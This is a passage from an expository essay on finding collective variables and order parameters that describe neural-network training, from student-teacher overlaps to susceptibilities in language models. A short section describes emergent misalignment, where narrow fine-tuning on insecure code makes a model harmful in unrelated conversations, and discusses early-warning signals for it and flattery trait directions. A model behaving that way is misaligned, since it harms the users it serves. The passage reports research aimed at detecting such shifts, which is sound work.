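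Assuming that p and q are equal is mostly a convenience. The difference p² − q² stays constant during training, and if we call it c, the equation becomes τ·da/dt = √(c² + 4a²)·(s − a). This equation is still closed, with one extra constant. Saxe and colleagues trace the constant to a symmetry, since multiplying p by some factor and dividing q by the same factor leaves a unchanged. Conservation laws in physics come from symmetries in the same way, and Simon and colleagues report that researchers have since found similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks.

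The assumption of separate directions matters more, because modes that share hidden units compete for them. Saxe and colleagues tested this assumption by training a network with 32 hidden units to associate 32 items with 1,000 properties each, drawn from a branching hierarchy. The network had 32,000 weights in its output layer alone, but at most 32 modes. Because it started from small random weights, its modes competed. This delayed learning somewhat, but the formula still approximated the learning curves reasonably well. A network with S-shaped hidden units behaved similarly, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

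As variables in a theory of training, the modes do well on closure and on prediction in advance, and there are far fewer modes than weights. But a linear network can't do most of what makes large networks interesting. It also learns only modes that one can compute from the data without training, so it can't show how a network builds a feature that simple correlations don't reveal.

### Seven numbers for a student and a teacher

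In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla derived collective variables for a network with nonlinear units. Like Mele and colleagues three decades later, they trained a student network to imitate a teacher network with fixed weights. They updated the student's weights after each random input and used each input only once.

Each hidden unit i of the student has a list of incoming weights, which we can treat as a vector Jᵢ. For an input x, the unit computes the weighted sum uᵢ = Jᵢ·x and applies an S-shaped function g to it. The network's output is the sum of g(uᵢ) over its units. The teacher works the same way, with weight vectors Bₙ and weighted sums tₙ = Bₙ·x. The collective variables are the overlaps between these vectors:

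Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ and Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ.

Q₁₁ is the squared length of the first student vector. Q₁₂ measures how much the two student units resemble each other, and R₁₂ measures how much student unit 1 resembles teacher unit 2.

With two student units and two teacher units, there are three different Q values, since Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ are equal, and four R values. The teacher's overlaps with itself are constants, so these seven numbers describe the student's progress whatever the size of the input, even if the input has a million components and the student has two million weights.

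Seven numbers are enough because the error depends on the weights only through the sums uᵢ and tₙ. Each of these adds up a very large number of independent random terms, so together they follow a Gaussian distribution, the multivariable version of the bell curve. Such a distribution is completely determined by its averages and its covariances, which measure how the sums vary together. The averages here are zero and the covariances are the overlaps. Anything averaged over inputs is therefore a function of the overlaps, including the error and the rate at which the overlaps themselves change. Saad and Solla's equations of motion are

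dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢtₙ⟩,

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢuₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖuᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩.

Here α is the number of examples seen divided by the number of input components, η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. The error signal δᵢ is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope of g at uᵢ.

Goldt, Advani and colleagues later proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) that these equations become exact as the number of input components, N, goes to infinity. Over a training run of given length, the expected gap between the real overlaps and the calculated ones is at most a constant divided by √N. The proof requires a smooth, bounded g and a finite number of hidden units. In their simulations, with 784 input components and four teacher units, the calculated error closely followed the error in a single training run.

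### The plateau and specialization

If the two teacher vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the learning rate is small, Saad and Solla's formulas show that the student soon reaches a state in which all four R values are 1/√6, or about 0.41, and all three Q values are 1/3. Both student units then point halfway between the two teacher units, at 45 degrees to each. The error is about 0.012, compared with 0.33 for a student whose weights are all zero. It plateaus there because the student has learned what the teacher's units have in common and can't improve further while its own two units are identical.

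This symmetric state is unstable, like the zero solution for a cold magnet. Random starting weights leave student unit 1 slightly closer to one teacher unit than to the other, and training amplifies the difference. R₁₁ grows while R₁₂ shrinks, or the reverse, and the second student unit turns towards the other teacher unit. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference takes about 350 examples per input component to grow tenfold, so a more symmetric start lengthens the plateau. Eventually each student unit matches one teacher unit, which Saad and Solla call specialization, and the error drops to zero.

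The difference R₁₁ − R₁₂ behaves like magnetization. It is zero on the plateau and then becomes positive or negative, depending on which teacher unit the first student unit has matched. Both outcomes solve the task equally well, just as a magnet has the same energy at +0.71 and −0.71. The student specializes over training time, whereas a magnet orders when its temperature changes, but specialization can also depend on a control parameter, the size of the training set. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft–committee machines*, studied students in thermal equilibrium, in the limit of high training temperature, where the fit to the data is very loose. For two hidden units, they found a continuous phase transition from unspecialized to specialized students at a critical training set size.

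R₁₁ also measures feature learning. Teacher unit 1 responds to a property of the input that determines the correct answer, and R₁₁ measures how far a student unit has come to represent that property. R₁₁ therefore describes what the network has learned and is also an order parameter in the equations for how it learns.

Goldt and colleagues used the overlaps to predict the final error of a student that has more units than its teacher, when the teacher's answers contain a little noise. For a small learning rate, this error is proportional to L + M/√3, where M is the number of teacher units and L is the number of surplus student units. A student with five units learning from a teacher with two should end with about 3.6 times the error of a student with two units. The surplus units have no teacher units to match, so they pick up noise. The group's simulations agreed with the calculated errors.

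The one-to-one matching of units depends on the S-shaped activation function, however. When Goldt and colleagues replaced it with one that sets negative values to zero, each student unit overlapped with several teacher units. One can still calculate the overlaps, but no student unit stands for a single feature, so an effective theory can't treat the choice of activation function as a microscopic detail here.

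### Where the overlaps stop being enough

The derivation needs a fresh input at every step. If the student sees the same examples repeatedly, its weights become correlated with those examples. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, examined training sets whose size is proportional to the number of input components, and found that the weighted sums no longer follow a Gaussian distribution. The overlaps then don't determine the averages in the equations of motion, and the theory has to account for which examples the training set contains.

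The derivation also needs a narrow network. If a student and a teacher each have 1,000 hidden units, there are a million R values and about half a million Q values. If the input also has about 1,000 components, there are more overlaps than weights in the student. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, studied this case, in which the width and the input size grow together. They could not follow every overlap, so they followed the distribution of overlaps, using the averages of the overlaps and of their squares and higher powers.

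These averages correspond to parts of the task. If we write the activation function as a sum of linear, quadratic and higher-degree terms, the error splits exactly into one contribution from each. Early in training, the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. The overlaps have an approximately Gaussian distribution, and the equations close on two order parameters. With 1,000 input components, a typical overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit is still only about 0.03, no more than expected by chance. The student has a good quadratic approximation to the whole teacher without matching any of its units.

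Then a sizeable fraction of the student's units start to match particular teacher units, and the two variables are no longer enough. Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of variables for this stage, but they estimated that the time until it begins grows as kʳ/(log k)^(r−2), where k is the width and r is the lowest degree above two that the activation function contains. If r is 3, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units multiplies the time by about 7.3. This estimate is useful for predicting when features arrive, but the two-variable theory holds only until then.

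A similar trade-off exists in infinitely wide networks, which Simon and colleagues divide into two regimes. In the lazy regime, the fixed-kernel case that Peraza Coppola and colleagues started from, one can calculate the whole course of training, but no new features form. In the rich regime, features do form, but one has to track a changing distribution over all the neurons. Saad and Solla's student is valuable because its equations stay closed while its features form, but it has only a few hidden units.

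### Order parameters for networks trained on images

More recent calculations replace the teacher with real data, and the variables become less like features. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) analysed networks with one hidden layer, whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. They assigned a probability to every possible setting of the weights, higher for those that fit the data well, instead of following training step by step. A temperature sets how loose the fit may be. The main variable in this theory is a single number, Q̄, which rescales the kernel of an infinitely wide network. Its value is the solution of one equation, which depends on the data and the temperature.

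From Q̄ they calculated the distance between the average hidden-layer activations of two classes of images. For 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, this distance rises with temperature and then falls. The peak nearly disappears when the labels are random, and it vanishes as the network becomes much wider than the dataset. The distance therefore reflects something the network has learned about the task. The theory also predicts that the weights into the hidden layer, which are independent at infinite width, become correlated in finite networks.

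Corti and colleagues connect the peak to earlier gradient descent experiments, in which the two classes first moved apart and then came closer together as the network learned the hardest examples. That connection is an interpretation, because temperature in their theory is not the same as training time. They also find that the network's average output has the same form as that of an infinitely wide network with a rescaled kernel. A variable can therefore be enough to predict the output without capturing the evidence in the hidden layer that features have formed.

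In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) tracked the singular values of the weight matrices in deeper networks during training. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. In a random matrix, they form a continuous band, called the bulk, whose shape is known exactly. Training adds structure to the matrix, and once a learned direction is strong enough, its singular value separates from the bulk as an outlier.

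Their theory predicts when this happens using correlation functions and response functions. Correlation functions measure how similar the network's internal signals are at two moments in training, and response functions measure how much a small push at one moment changes the signals at another. A matrix built from these functions has a determinant of zero wherever there is an outlier. Random-matrix theorists had solved a similar problem for signals that are independent of the noise, but in a trained network the learned directions depend on the random starting weights. The response functions account for this dependence.

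For a network with three hidden layers that learned a simple polynomial, the calculated outliers accurately matched the simulated ones. The picture also held for image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the bulk stayed in place and the outliers moved in nearly the same way at widths of 256 and 2,048. It did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet, which has far more image classes, or for language models. Training reshaped the whole bulk of these networks instead of producing a few outliers, so a few outlying directions don't adequately describe how training changes a language model's weights. Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs, and a simplified linear model with many outputs reproduced it.

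Even where the theory works, its variables are less compact than seven overlaps. Each training example gives one signal at each step, and the correlation functions need an entry for every pair of signals. A run of 100 steps with ten examples per step gives 1,000 signals, so each function is a table with a million entries. In practice, the learned directions usually occupy a much smaller space, but the equations don't show in advance which few combinations will matter.

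### Entropy and trace of the tangent kernel

Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Collective variables of neural networks*, went to the other extreme and summarized the state of a network in two numbers. They began with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one input affects the output for another. If f(xₚ) is the network's output for input p and L is the loss, then under gradient descent

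df(xₚ)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₚᵢ·∂L/∂f(xᵢ).

The kernel entry Θₚᵢ is large if changing the weights to adjust the output for input i also moves the output for input p. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, acts like an overall learning rate. The entropy is −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are the kernel's eigenvalues divided by their sum.

A kernel for two inputs with 1 in both diagonal positions has a trace of 2 whatever its other entries are, but its entropy depends on those entries. If they are 0, the network learns each input separately, and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two inputs. If they are 0.9, the network treats the inputs almost as one, and the entropy is 0.20.

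On images of handwritten digits, Tovey and colleagues found that entropy usually dropped early in training. It then stayed low in small networks but rose again in larger ones, which they interpret as the network learning to separate inputs that it had treated alike. They propose this rise as a definition of deep learning. Entropy rose throughout training in all the other networks they measured, including an image classifier, a transformer that labelled parts of speech in ancient Greek, and a network that predicted the properties of molecules. Deeper networks ended up with higher entropy and lower error with one activation function, but not with another.

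Tovey and colleagues' most suggestive result comes from a network that learned to play the video game Pong. After about 1,000 episodes, the entropy and trace rose sharply in the episode just before the network began to win. The rise would not have worked as a forecast of this abrupt change, because computing the kernel required data from after it. Tovey and colleagues used game positions collected from untrained, partly successful and fully trained players. They also did not specify in advance the entropy value at which the change would occur.

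Entropy and trace lack closure, as a small example shows. Replacing the entries of 0.9 in the kernel above with −0.9 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and so the entropy and trace too. But with the first kernel, the network learns what the two inputs' correct outputs have in common 19 times as fast as it learns how they differ, and the second kernel swaps these rates. Predicting what the network learns next requires the eigenvectors, which entropy and trace leave out. Tovey and colleagues derive the evolution of the outputs from the equations of training, but their evidence about how the entropy itself evolves is empirical. Their variables are better suited to measuring the state of training than to predicting its course.

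### Features without a teacher

The overlaps R can be computed only by someone who knows the teacher. In Saad and Solla's problem, the researcher built the teacher and can look up its weights, but nobody has a list of the true features behind a corpus of text. The student's own overlaps, Q, would still be measurable, but on the plateau they show specialization later than R does. For example, say R₁₁ has risen by 0.05 and R₁₂ has dropped by 0.05, with the opposite changes in the second unit. The two R values then differ by 0.1, while Q₁₁ and Q₁₂ differ by only 0.01 and the error, to a first approximation, hasn't changed.

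A second limitation is the reliance on simple data. Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs, and Saad and Solla assume random ones. Simon and colleagues accept that much of deep learning theory has relied on highly simplified data, and they list a theory of natural data among the main open problems. They also note that no one has a general solvable model of a deep network that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs. To people who doubt that such work can reach large language models, they reply that partial theories are already useful. For example, theory explains how to choose a learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a much larger one.

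A third objection is that we can learn too little about meaning from the variables. An auditor checking whether a model is hiding something would learn almost nothing from its sharpness or its tangent-kernel entropy. Simon and colleagues agree that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They expect interpretability to answer those questions, and learning mechanics to give interpretability firmer foundations. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions, that they are confined to particular components, that few are active at once, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could establish when each assumption holds and explain why a mechanism forms, as evolution explains why an organ exists.

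So far, the equations of training have mostly explained features that people had already recognized. Interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, which are parts of language models that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and theorists then built simplified models in which such parts emerge. Theorists also derived the wave-like features that networks use for modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, after researchers found them in trained networks. This is a normal way for a science to develop, but the original hope was to use the equations to work out which features to look for.

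The two sciences need a common definition of a feature to share a variable, and they don't have one. Corti and colleagues report no consensus even on what feature learning is. Simon and colleagues find agreement only that, at a minimum, a network's hidden activations on a given input must change during training. They ask how to define features formally, and leave the question open. They also ask whether sparse features and circuits might emerge as the solution to a minimization problem, if training turns out to favour functions that are simple in some precise sense.

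Saad and Solla's equations close because the teacher's vectors determine the correct answer to every input. Replacing those vectors with directions from a sparse autoencoder could avoid the need for a definition, but the new directions aren't guaranteed to determine the correct answers. Each unit's overlaps with them might therefore describe the network well without determining how it changes.

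## The case for variables measured from behaviour and response

We can measure a language model from outside and look for regularities, even though it has no teacher whose weights we can look up. Robert Boyle did this with gases in the seventeenth century. He found that halving the volume of trapped air at constant temperature doubles its pressure, long before physicists agreed that gases consist of molecules. Thermodynamics grew out of laws like this one, and statistical mechanics later supplied the mechanism.

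The 2025 essay *Interpretability through two lenses* recommends the same order of work for language models. Like Simon and colleagues, it compares interpretability to biology, but it argues that research on features and circuits adds to the complexity it was meant to reduce. Researchers attach auxiliary networks to a model, extract millions of features, and then face an astronomical number of possible circuits. A physicist would instead look for a few quantities that obey simple laws across many models. The essay presents this as a complement to the biological approach.

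Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that years of work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their components, have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave. They blame a flawed foundational assumption. Their criticism supports studying networks from the top down, starting with the behaviour of the whole system. But it doesn't establish that the whole system obeys simple laws or that a small set of variables can describe it, and the essay's programme needs such a set.

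### One path for many networks

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks by their predictions rather than their weights. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using six architectures, three optimization methods, and a range of learning rates, batch sizes and random starts. They saved each network about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 snapshots.

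A snapshot assigns ten class probabilities to each of 50,000 training images. Since the ten must add up to 1, this makes 450,000 free numbers. To measure the distance between snapshots u and v, Mao and colleagues averaged the following quantity over all images:

−log Σ √(pᵤ(c)·pᵥ(c)),

where the sum runs over the classes c. The distance is zero if the snapshots agree exactly. For one image with two possible classes, a network that assigns 90 and 10 per cent is 0.11 away from one that assigns 50 and 50, and 0.51 away from one that assigns 10 and 90.

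They then looked for a map with few coordinates that preserves these distances. Three coordinates captured 76 per cent of the structure, as measured by explained stress, and 50 captured 98 per cent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three coordinates captured 84 per cent. The CIFAR-10 map is unusual because its second coordinate subtracts from the squared distance instead of adding to it, so two snapshots can look far apart on the map and still make nearly the same predictions.

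Some of the similarity was inevitable, because networks start out guessing almost uniformly and those that train well end up near the correct labels. But the paths also resemble one another in between, where they all depart from the shortest route. A network on that route would learn every image at the same rate, and Mao and colleagues suggest that real networks depart from it because they learn easy images first. Even networks first trained on random labels, which started somewhere quite different, soon joined the others. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design, only faster. Architecture affected the path most, and learning rate and starting weights had little effect. On images that the networks had not trained on, three coordinates captured 63 per cent, and the architectures were easier to tell apart.

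The map has few coordinates, and they are robust to many changes that should not matter. However, Mao and colleagues give no equation of motion for them, so a network's position on the map is not enough to predict how quickly it will move. They also define a single measure of progress, the position of the nearest point on the shortest route. It follows training error closely (R² = 0.95), but training error is easier to measure.

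It is also unclear how much the map reveals about networks. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear networks to argue that the low dimensionality comes from the task, not from limits on the networks' flexibility. If so, the map mostly describes CIFAR-10, and the modes that Saxe and colleagues calculated from data before training might explain it. We would then need other variables to distinguish networks that make the same predictions by different means.

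### How tokens move through the layers

The activations of a trained language model also follow a measurable path as they change from layer to layer. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into passages of 50 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They ran the passages through a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers and 1,024 activations per token. After each layer they recorded the activations of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one, so each passage gave a path of 24 points.

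The paths formed a tight bundle that turned and widened smoothly. Sarfati and colleagues treated the layer number t as time and predicted a token's position τ layers later with a linear rule:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ)·Λ·R(t)ᵀ·x(t) + w.

Read from right to left, the rule expresses the position x(t) in terms of the bundle's main directions at layer t, stretches each coordinate by as much as the bundle has widened, and rotates the result to the main directions at the later layer, t+τ. The last term, w, is the error, which followed a bell curve with the same variance in every direction. That variance was 0.64·exp(0.18(t+τ)) whichever layer the prediction started from, or about 5.5 for predictions of layer 12 and 48 for predictions of layer 24.

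Taking very small steps turns the rule into a Langevin equation, the kind physicists use for a particle that drifts through a fluid while molecules knock it about:

dx = A(t)·x·dt + √(αλ·exp(λt))·dW.

Here A(t) contains the rates of rotation and stretching, dW is a random kick, α is 0.64 and λ is 0.18. The network itself has no randomness, so the kicks represent whatever the linear rule leaves out.

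The rule does well when judged on the whole bundle. A linear classifier used to distinguish predicted positions from real ones was right between 46 and 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Rules of the same form with different constants fitted Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except at the last layer of the three newer models. The rule failed for a GPT-2 with random weights, so the pattern results from training.

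The saving in variables is smaller than it first seems, because the rule needs a rotation for every layer as well as two constants for the noise. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free numbers. Sarfati and colleagues found that they could recover most of the model's output from only the 256 main directions at each layer, a quarter of the original number, but these directions change from layer to layer.

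Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a passage lies in how it departs from the bundle. This raises a bigger difficulty, because their equation would then describe the bundle accurately but treat as noise the departures that determine the next word.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested whether a law of this type can generate whole paths in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For each of 25,268 tokens, Quemy averaged the model's activations over all the places where that token came next, and then fitted the law to 80 per cent of the resulting paths. For each remaining path, Quemy started from the true first position and used the law to generate the other twelve steps. The spread of the generated paths was about half that of the real paths in the middle of the network and about a quarter after the last step.

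Quemy then replaced the fresh random kicks with the errors from one real path, kept in order. The spread rose to between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real spread at every layer before the last. The errors probably carry lasting information about which token is which, which is destroyed by drawing new errors at each step. Unlike the term that Bohm and Pines could drop, this neglected part persists from layer to layer, so the position alone does not give closure.

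Quemy also checked whether the drift is linear. When the activations were compressed to 16 coordinates, a quadratic rule explained 83 per cent of the variation in a typical step and a linear rule explained 69 per cent, but most of this gap came from the compression. Without compression, the nonlinear part made up about 3 per cent of an averaged step and 17 per cent of a step in a single context, so a linear law describes averages better than individual cases.

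Quemy also found something closer to a conservation law. Tokens that start near the average direction tend to stay near it, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between the first and last layers, and tokens in crowded regions tend to stay in crowded regions. Both patterns held in two collections of text and two models.

Other researchers have looked for variables in a model's written reasoning. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) models the movement from one sentence to the next with a stochastic equation whose drift depends on a hidden regime. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single variable, the fraction of a problem's clues that the model has found so far, and derives an equation for it with a mean-field approximation like the one for the magnet. The curves of this fraction over time are reproducible when averaged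 over many attempts, but the equation fits them only partly.

### Susceptibility, from magnets to attention heads

Instead of watching a system, one can push it and measure the response. If we add a weak external field b to the mean-field magnet, measured in units of temperature, its equation becomes

m = tanh((Tc·m + b)/T).

Above the critical temperature m is small, and tanh of a small number is roughly the number itself, so m = b/(T − Tc). The susceptibility is the response per unit of field, 1/(T − Tc). At T = 1.2 Tc it equals 5/Tc, compared with 0.83/Tc for spins that don't interact. Interactions therefore make the magnet six times as responsive, and an experimenter can discover this without observing individual spins. The susceptibility also grows without limit as the magnet cools towards Tc, so an experimenter can tell that the ordered phase is near while the magnetization is still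 zero.

Applying the field is not strictly necessary. In equilibrium, a system's response to a weak push is proportional to how much it fluctuates when nobody pushes it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used this principle to define susceptibilities for networks. Their field is a change in the data. They mix a small share h of new text, such as computer code, into the training distribution q:

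q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′.

For the thermal motion of spins, they substitute random variation of the weights w around their trained values w*. Each setting has a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The first term makes settings with a high loss L unlikely, with nβ acting as an inverse temperature. The second keeps the weights close to w*. For magnetization, they substitute φ, the rise in the loss when only one component's weights vary. The component is usually an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in a text. The susceptibility is then

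χ = (1/nβ)·d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where the angle brackets denote an average over the varied weights, the derivative is taken at h = 0, and ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. The covariance on the right is what makes the method practical. A researcher can estimate the response without retraining the network, by varying the weights slightly and recording how the two losses move together.

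Suppose three small changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one next word, relative to the average, by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance between the two sets of increases is 0.013, so χ is −0.013. Damaging the head raises the loss on this word more than on most, which suggests the head helps predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive χ indicates "suppression", meaning that the head hinders the word's prediction.

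The method comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian theory of models in which many different weight settings perform equally well. The average rise in loss as the weights vary around w*, multiplied by nβ, estimates the model's complexity there. If the weights can vary widely with little rise in loss, the model counts as simple. A component's susceptibility is roughly how fast its complexity changes as the data change.

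Baker and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 3 million weights and 16 heads in two layers. They estimated each head's response to many thousands of tokens and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. One pattern, shared by all the heads, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It largely reflected where words begin and end. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but like the rare feature that a variance ranking would discard, it was informative. It separated the induction circuit (the induction heads and the heads that work with them) from all the other heads, and did so in four networks trained from different random starts.

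Recovering the induction circuit was a check on the method, since earlier work had already identified it in this network. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibilities to look for new structure in the same network as it trained. They plotted its tokens as points, with tokens that had similar responses close together. One group, which they named the spacing fin, split off from the main body. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and the number of preceding spaces increases towards its edge, so the network seems to have some way of counting spaces. Wang and colleagues do not know how it works, and they warn that the fin's prominence probably depends on how their tokenizer divides text. Under the top-down view, research should find such regularities first and then look for their mechanisms.

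The four networks used different heads for the same jobs, but their clouds had very similar shapes. The response to repeated sequences began to rise around step 2,000 of training, well before the usual score for induction heads, which changed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500. This early rise is promising for a variable meant to predict change, but a measure of how strongly the heads in the circuit connect began to rise at about the same time. Wang and colleagues also read the curves from completed runs and did not name in advance a value at which the circuit would appear.

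Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) then studied Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They grouped 780,000 tokens by response and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence openers like "Thus" and the opening brackets of mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This is good evidence that responses reflect something general about language models, but 510 clusters is not a small set of variables, and no law describes how they change.

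Gordon and colleagues do offer a theory of why the clusters form. Each token's response is, up to a constant, a sum over patterns in the data:

response to token = Σ (how strongly a pattern explains the token) × (how strongly the model responds to the pattern).

The first factor depends only on the data and the second only on the model. The patterns come from a singular value decomposition of next-word probabilities, much as Saxe and colleagues' modes came from correlations between inputs and outputs. The full distribution of real text is unknown, so nobody can compute the decomposition for it, and the clusters have to serve as evidence for the patterns.

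### Order parameters for a change in behaviour

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. An obvious order parameter is the share of harmful answers to a fixed set of questions. Researchers can track this share during fine-tuning without examining the model's internals.

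They can also ask how much of the overall change such a number captures. Suppose all of a model's answers are harmless before fine-tuning, and half are short and half are long. Afterwards, 60 per cent are short and harmless, 10 per cent are long and harmless, and 30 per cent are short and harmful, so 40 per cent of the answers have moved from one kind to another. The harmful share rose by 30 points, which captures three quarters of the change. The share of long answers fell by 40 points, which captures all of it. Length is the better order parameter by this measure even though harm is what we care about, so a variable that captures most of a change may still be the wrong one for a given purpose.

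*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who built an order-parameter framework for transitions of this kind. They found that the gradient norm, which is the steepness of the loss, peaks well before behaviour changes. This norm measures how hard the fine-tuning data push on the weights at each step. Its peak can therefore serve as an early warning without asking the model any questions.

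A peak in the gradient norm can warn that behaviour will change, but it does not provide a law for that change. A researcher can recognize a peak only after it has passed, and needs to know the usual delay to predict when behaviour will change. Harmless data can also produce large gradients, so the researcher needs to know how often a peak occurs with no bad behaviour afterwards. The gradient norm also does not indicate which behaviour will change, so it would have to be used with an order parameter that does.

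### Trait directions

A trait direction is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. One simple way to find it is to average the activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that don't. If the average activations of two units are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the direction is (2, 0), and the first unit's activation measures the trait.

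A trait direction is a direction in activation space, like a feature, but the researcher finds it by starting from a behaviour and working down. People can use Anthropic's persona vectors to nudge a model towards a personality trait. *Interpretability through two lenses* counts these vectors among the successes of the biological approach, but they would suit the top-down programme equally well.

If moving a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour, that is evidence of a causal effect. Predicting the effect of fine-tuning is a different task. Before fine-tuning, a researcher would measure how far the training examples lie along the direction (their projection) and use this to predict how much the trait will change. To count as a law, the relation between the projection and the change would have to be fixed using earlier datasets and then hold for new ones. A useful test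 case would be a dataset of novels with flattering villains. The text might lie far along the flattery direction even if training on it didn't make the model flatter anyone, in which case the projection would be a proxy.

### Prediction and control

Boyle's law gives the pressure of a gas at an untried volume. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* proposed a similar standard, that a variable is valuable only if people can steer it predictably and with little effort. The commenter also doubted that a few averages could reveal rare, narrow failures.

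Susceptibilities come closest to the standard, because their definition already refers to an intervention. *Patterning* (2026) states the relation as

dμ = χ·dh,

where dh lists small changes to the data, dμ lists the resulting changes in the components' average φ, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Suppose a first dataset raises two components' values by 2 and 1 per unit of added weight, and a second raises both by 1. To raise the first component by 0.1 and leave the second alone, we can solve the two equations and find that we should give the first dataset 0.1 more weight and the second 0.1 less. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to reward models, which score other models' answers during training, with the aim of removing biases from the scores.

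The relation holds only for small changes, however. In the magnet at T = 1.05 Tc, the formula m = b/(T − Tc) gives a magnetization of 2 for a field of 0.1 Tc, but m cannot exceed 1. The full mean-field equation gives about 0.55. Linear response is least reliable near a phase transition, although a rapidly growing susceptibility can still signal that one is near. The relation also describes an average over weights scattered around a trained network, and training on the new data may lead to different weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) allows for measuring the response again at other data distributions, which would let researchers follow a large change in small steps.

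Proponents can reply that early laws are usually incomplete. Sarfati and colleagues call their equation a first approximation and expect later versions to have less noise. They also imagine hybrid models in which a few equations move each token along the average path and a neural network handles the rest. Quemy's experiment indicates that the next version needs a component for each token that stays fixed along its path. The reply is fair if only a few such additions are needed, but if every token needs its own correction, the equation will gradually turn back into a list of details.

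*Interpretability through two lenses* answers the critical reader differently. The physics approach may never produce tools as direct as a steerable feature, but it could produce something like the second law of thermodynamics, a principle that guides research and can have great predictive force without being very precise or practical. An engineer who knows the second law can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining its gears. None of the variables measured so far rules anything out as firmly. Mao and colleagues' common path comes closest, since it suggests that an ordinary network won't learn CIFAR-10 by a very different route. Yet 370 of their training runs strayed from the path at some point, and more than half of those networks still fit the training images perfectly.

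## The case that no small set of variables will suffice

Coarse-graining, derivation and measurement, as ways of finding collective variables, all assume that a small set of such variables exists. Doubts about this predate modern neural networks. Weaver (1948) used billiard balls to explain the problem in *Science and Complexity*.

The methods of nineteenth-century mechanics are enough to calculate the path of one billiard ball and, with more effort, two or three. Ten or fifteen take too much work. With millions of balls the problem becomes easier, because statistical mechanics can predict how many hit a stretch of rail each second and how far a ball rolls, on average, between collisions. Weaver used the term disorganized complexity for problems like this, where each ball moves erratically but the averages are predictable. Life insurance works the same way, since a company can predict roughly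 how many customers will die in a year without knowing when any particular one will.

If someone lines up the balls along one rail and sets them rolling in parallel, they never collide, and the statistical predictions are wrong. Weaver thought that statistical methods also fail on many problems in biology, medicine and economics, because the parts depend on one another in an orderly way. He called this organized complexity. His examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does and what determines the price of wheat. Such problems may involve many variables or only a moderate number, but in either case "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages".

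The row of balls is an odd illustration, because the motion of one ball gives the motion of all the others, which makes the row easier to describe than the random table. The magnet's spins are also orderly below the critical temperature, yet its magnetization obeys a closed equation. Organization is a much bigger obstacle to a description in few variables when the parts do different jobs, as they do in a primrose.

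Weaver expected computers and teams from many disciplines to make great progress within fifty years. When Ross Wirth introduced a reprint of *Science and complexity* nearly sixty years later, he was surprised that the field had not got further, though he still shared Weaver's optimism.

### Patterns and particulars

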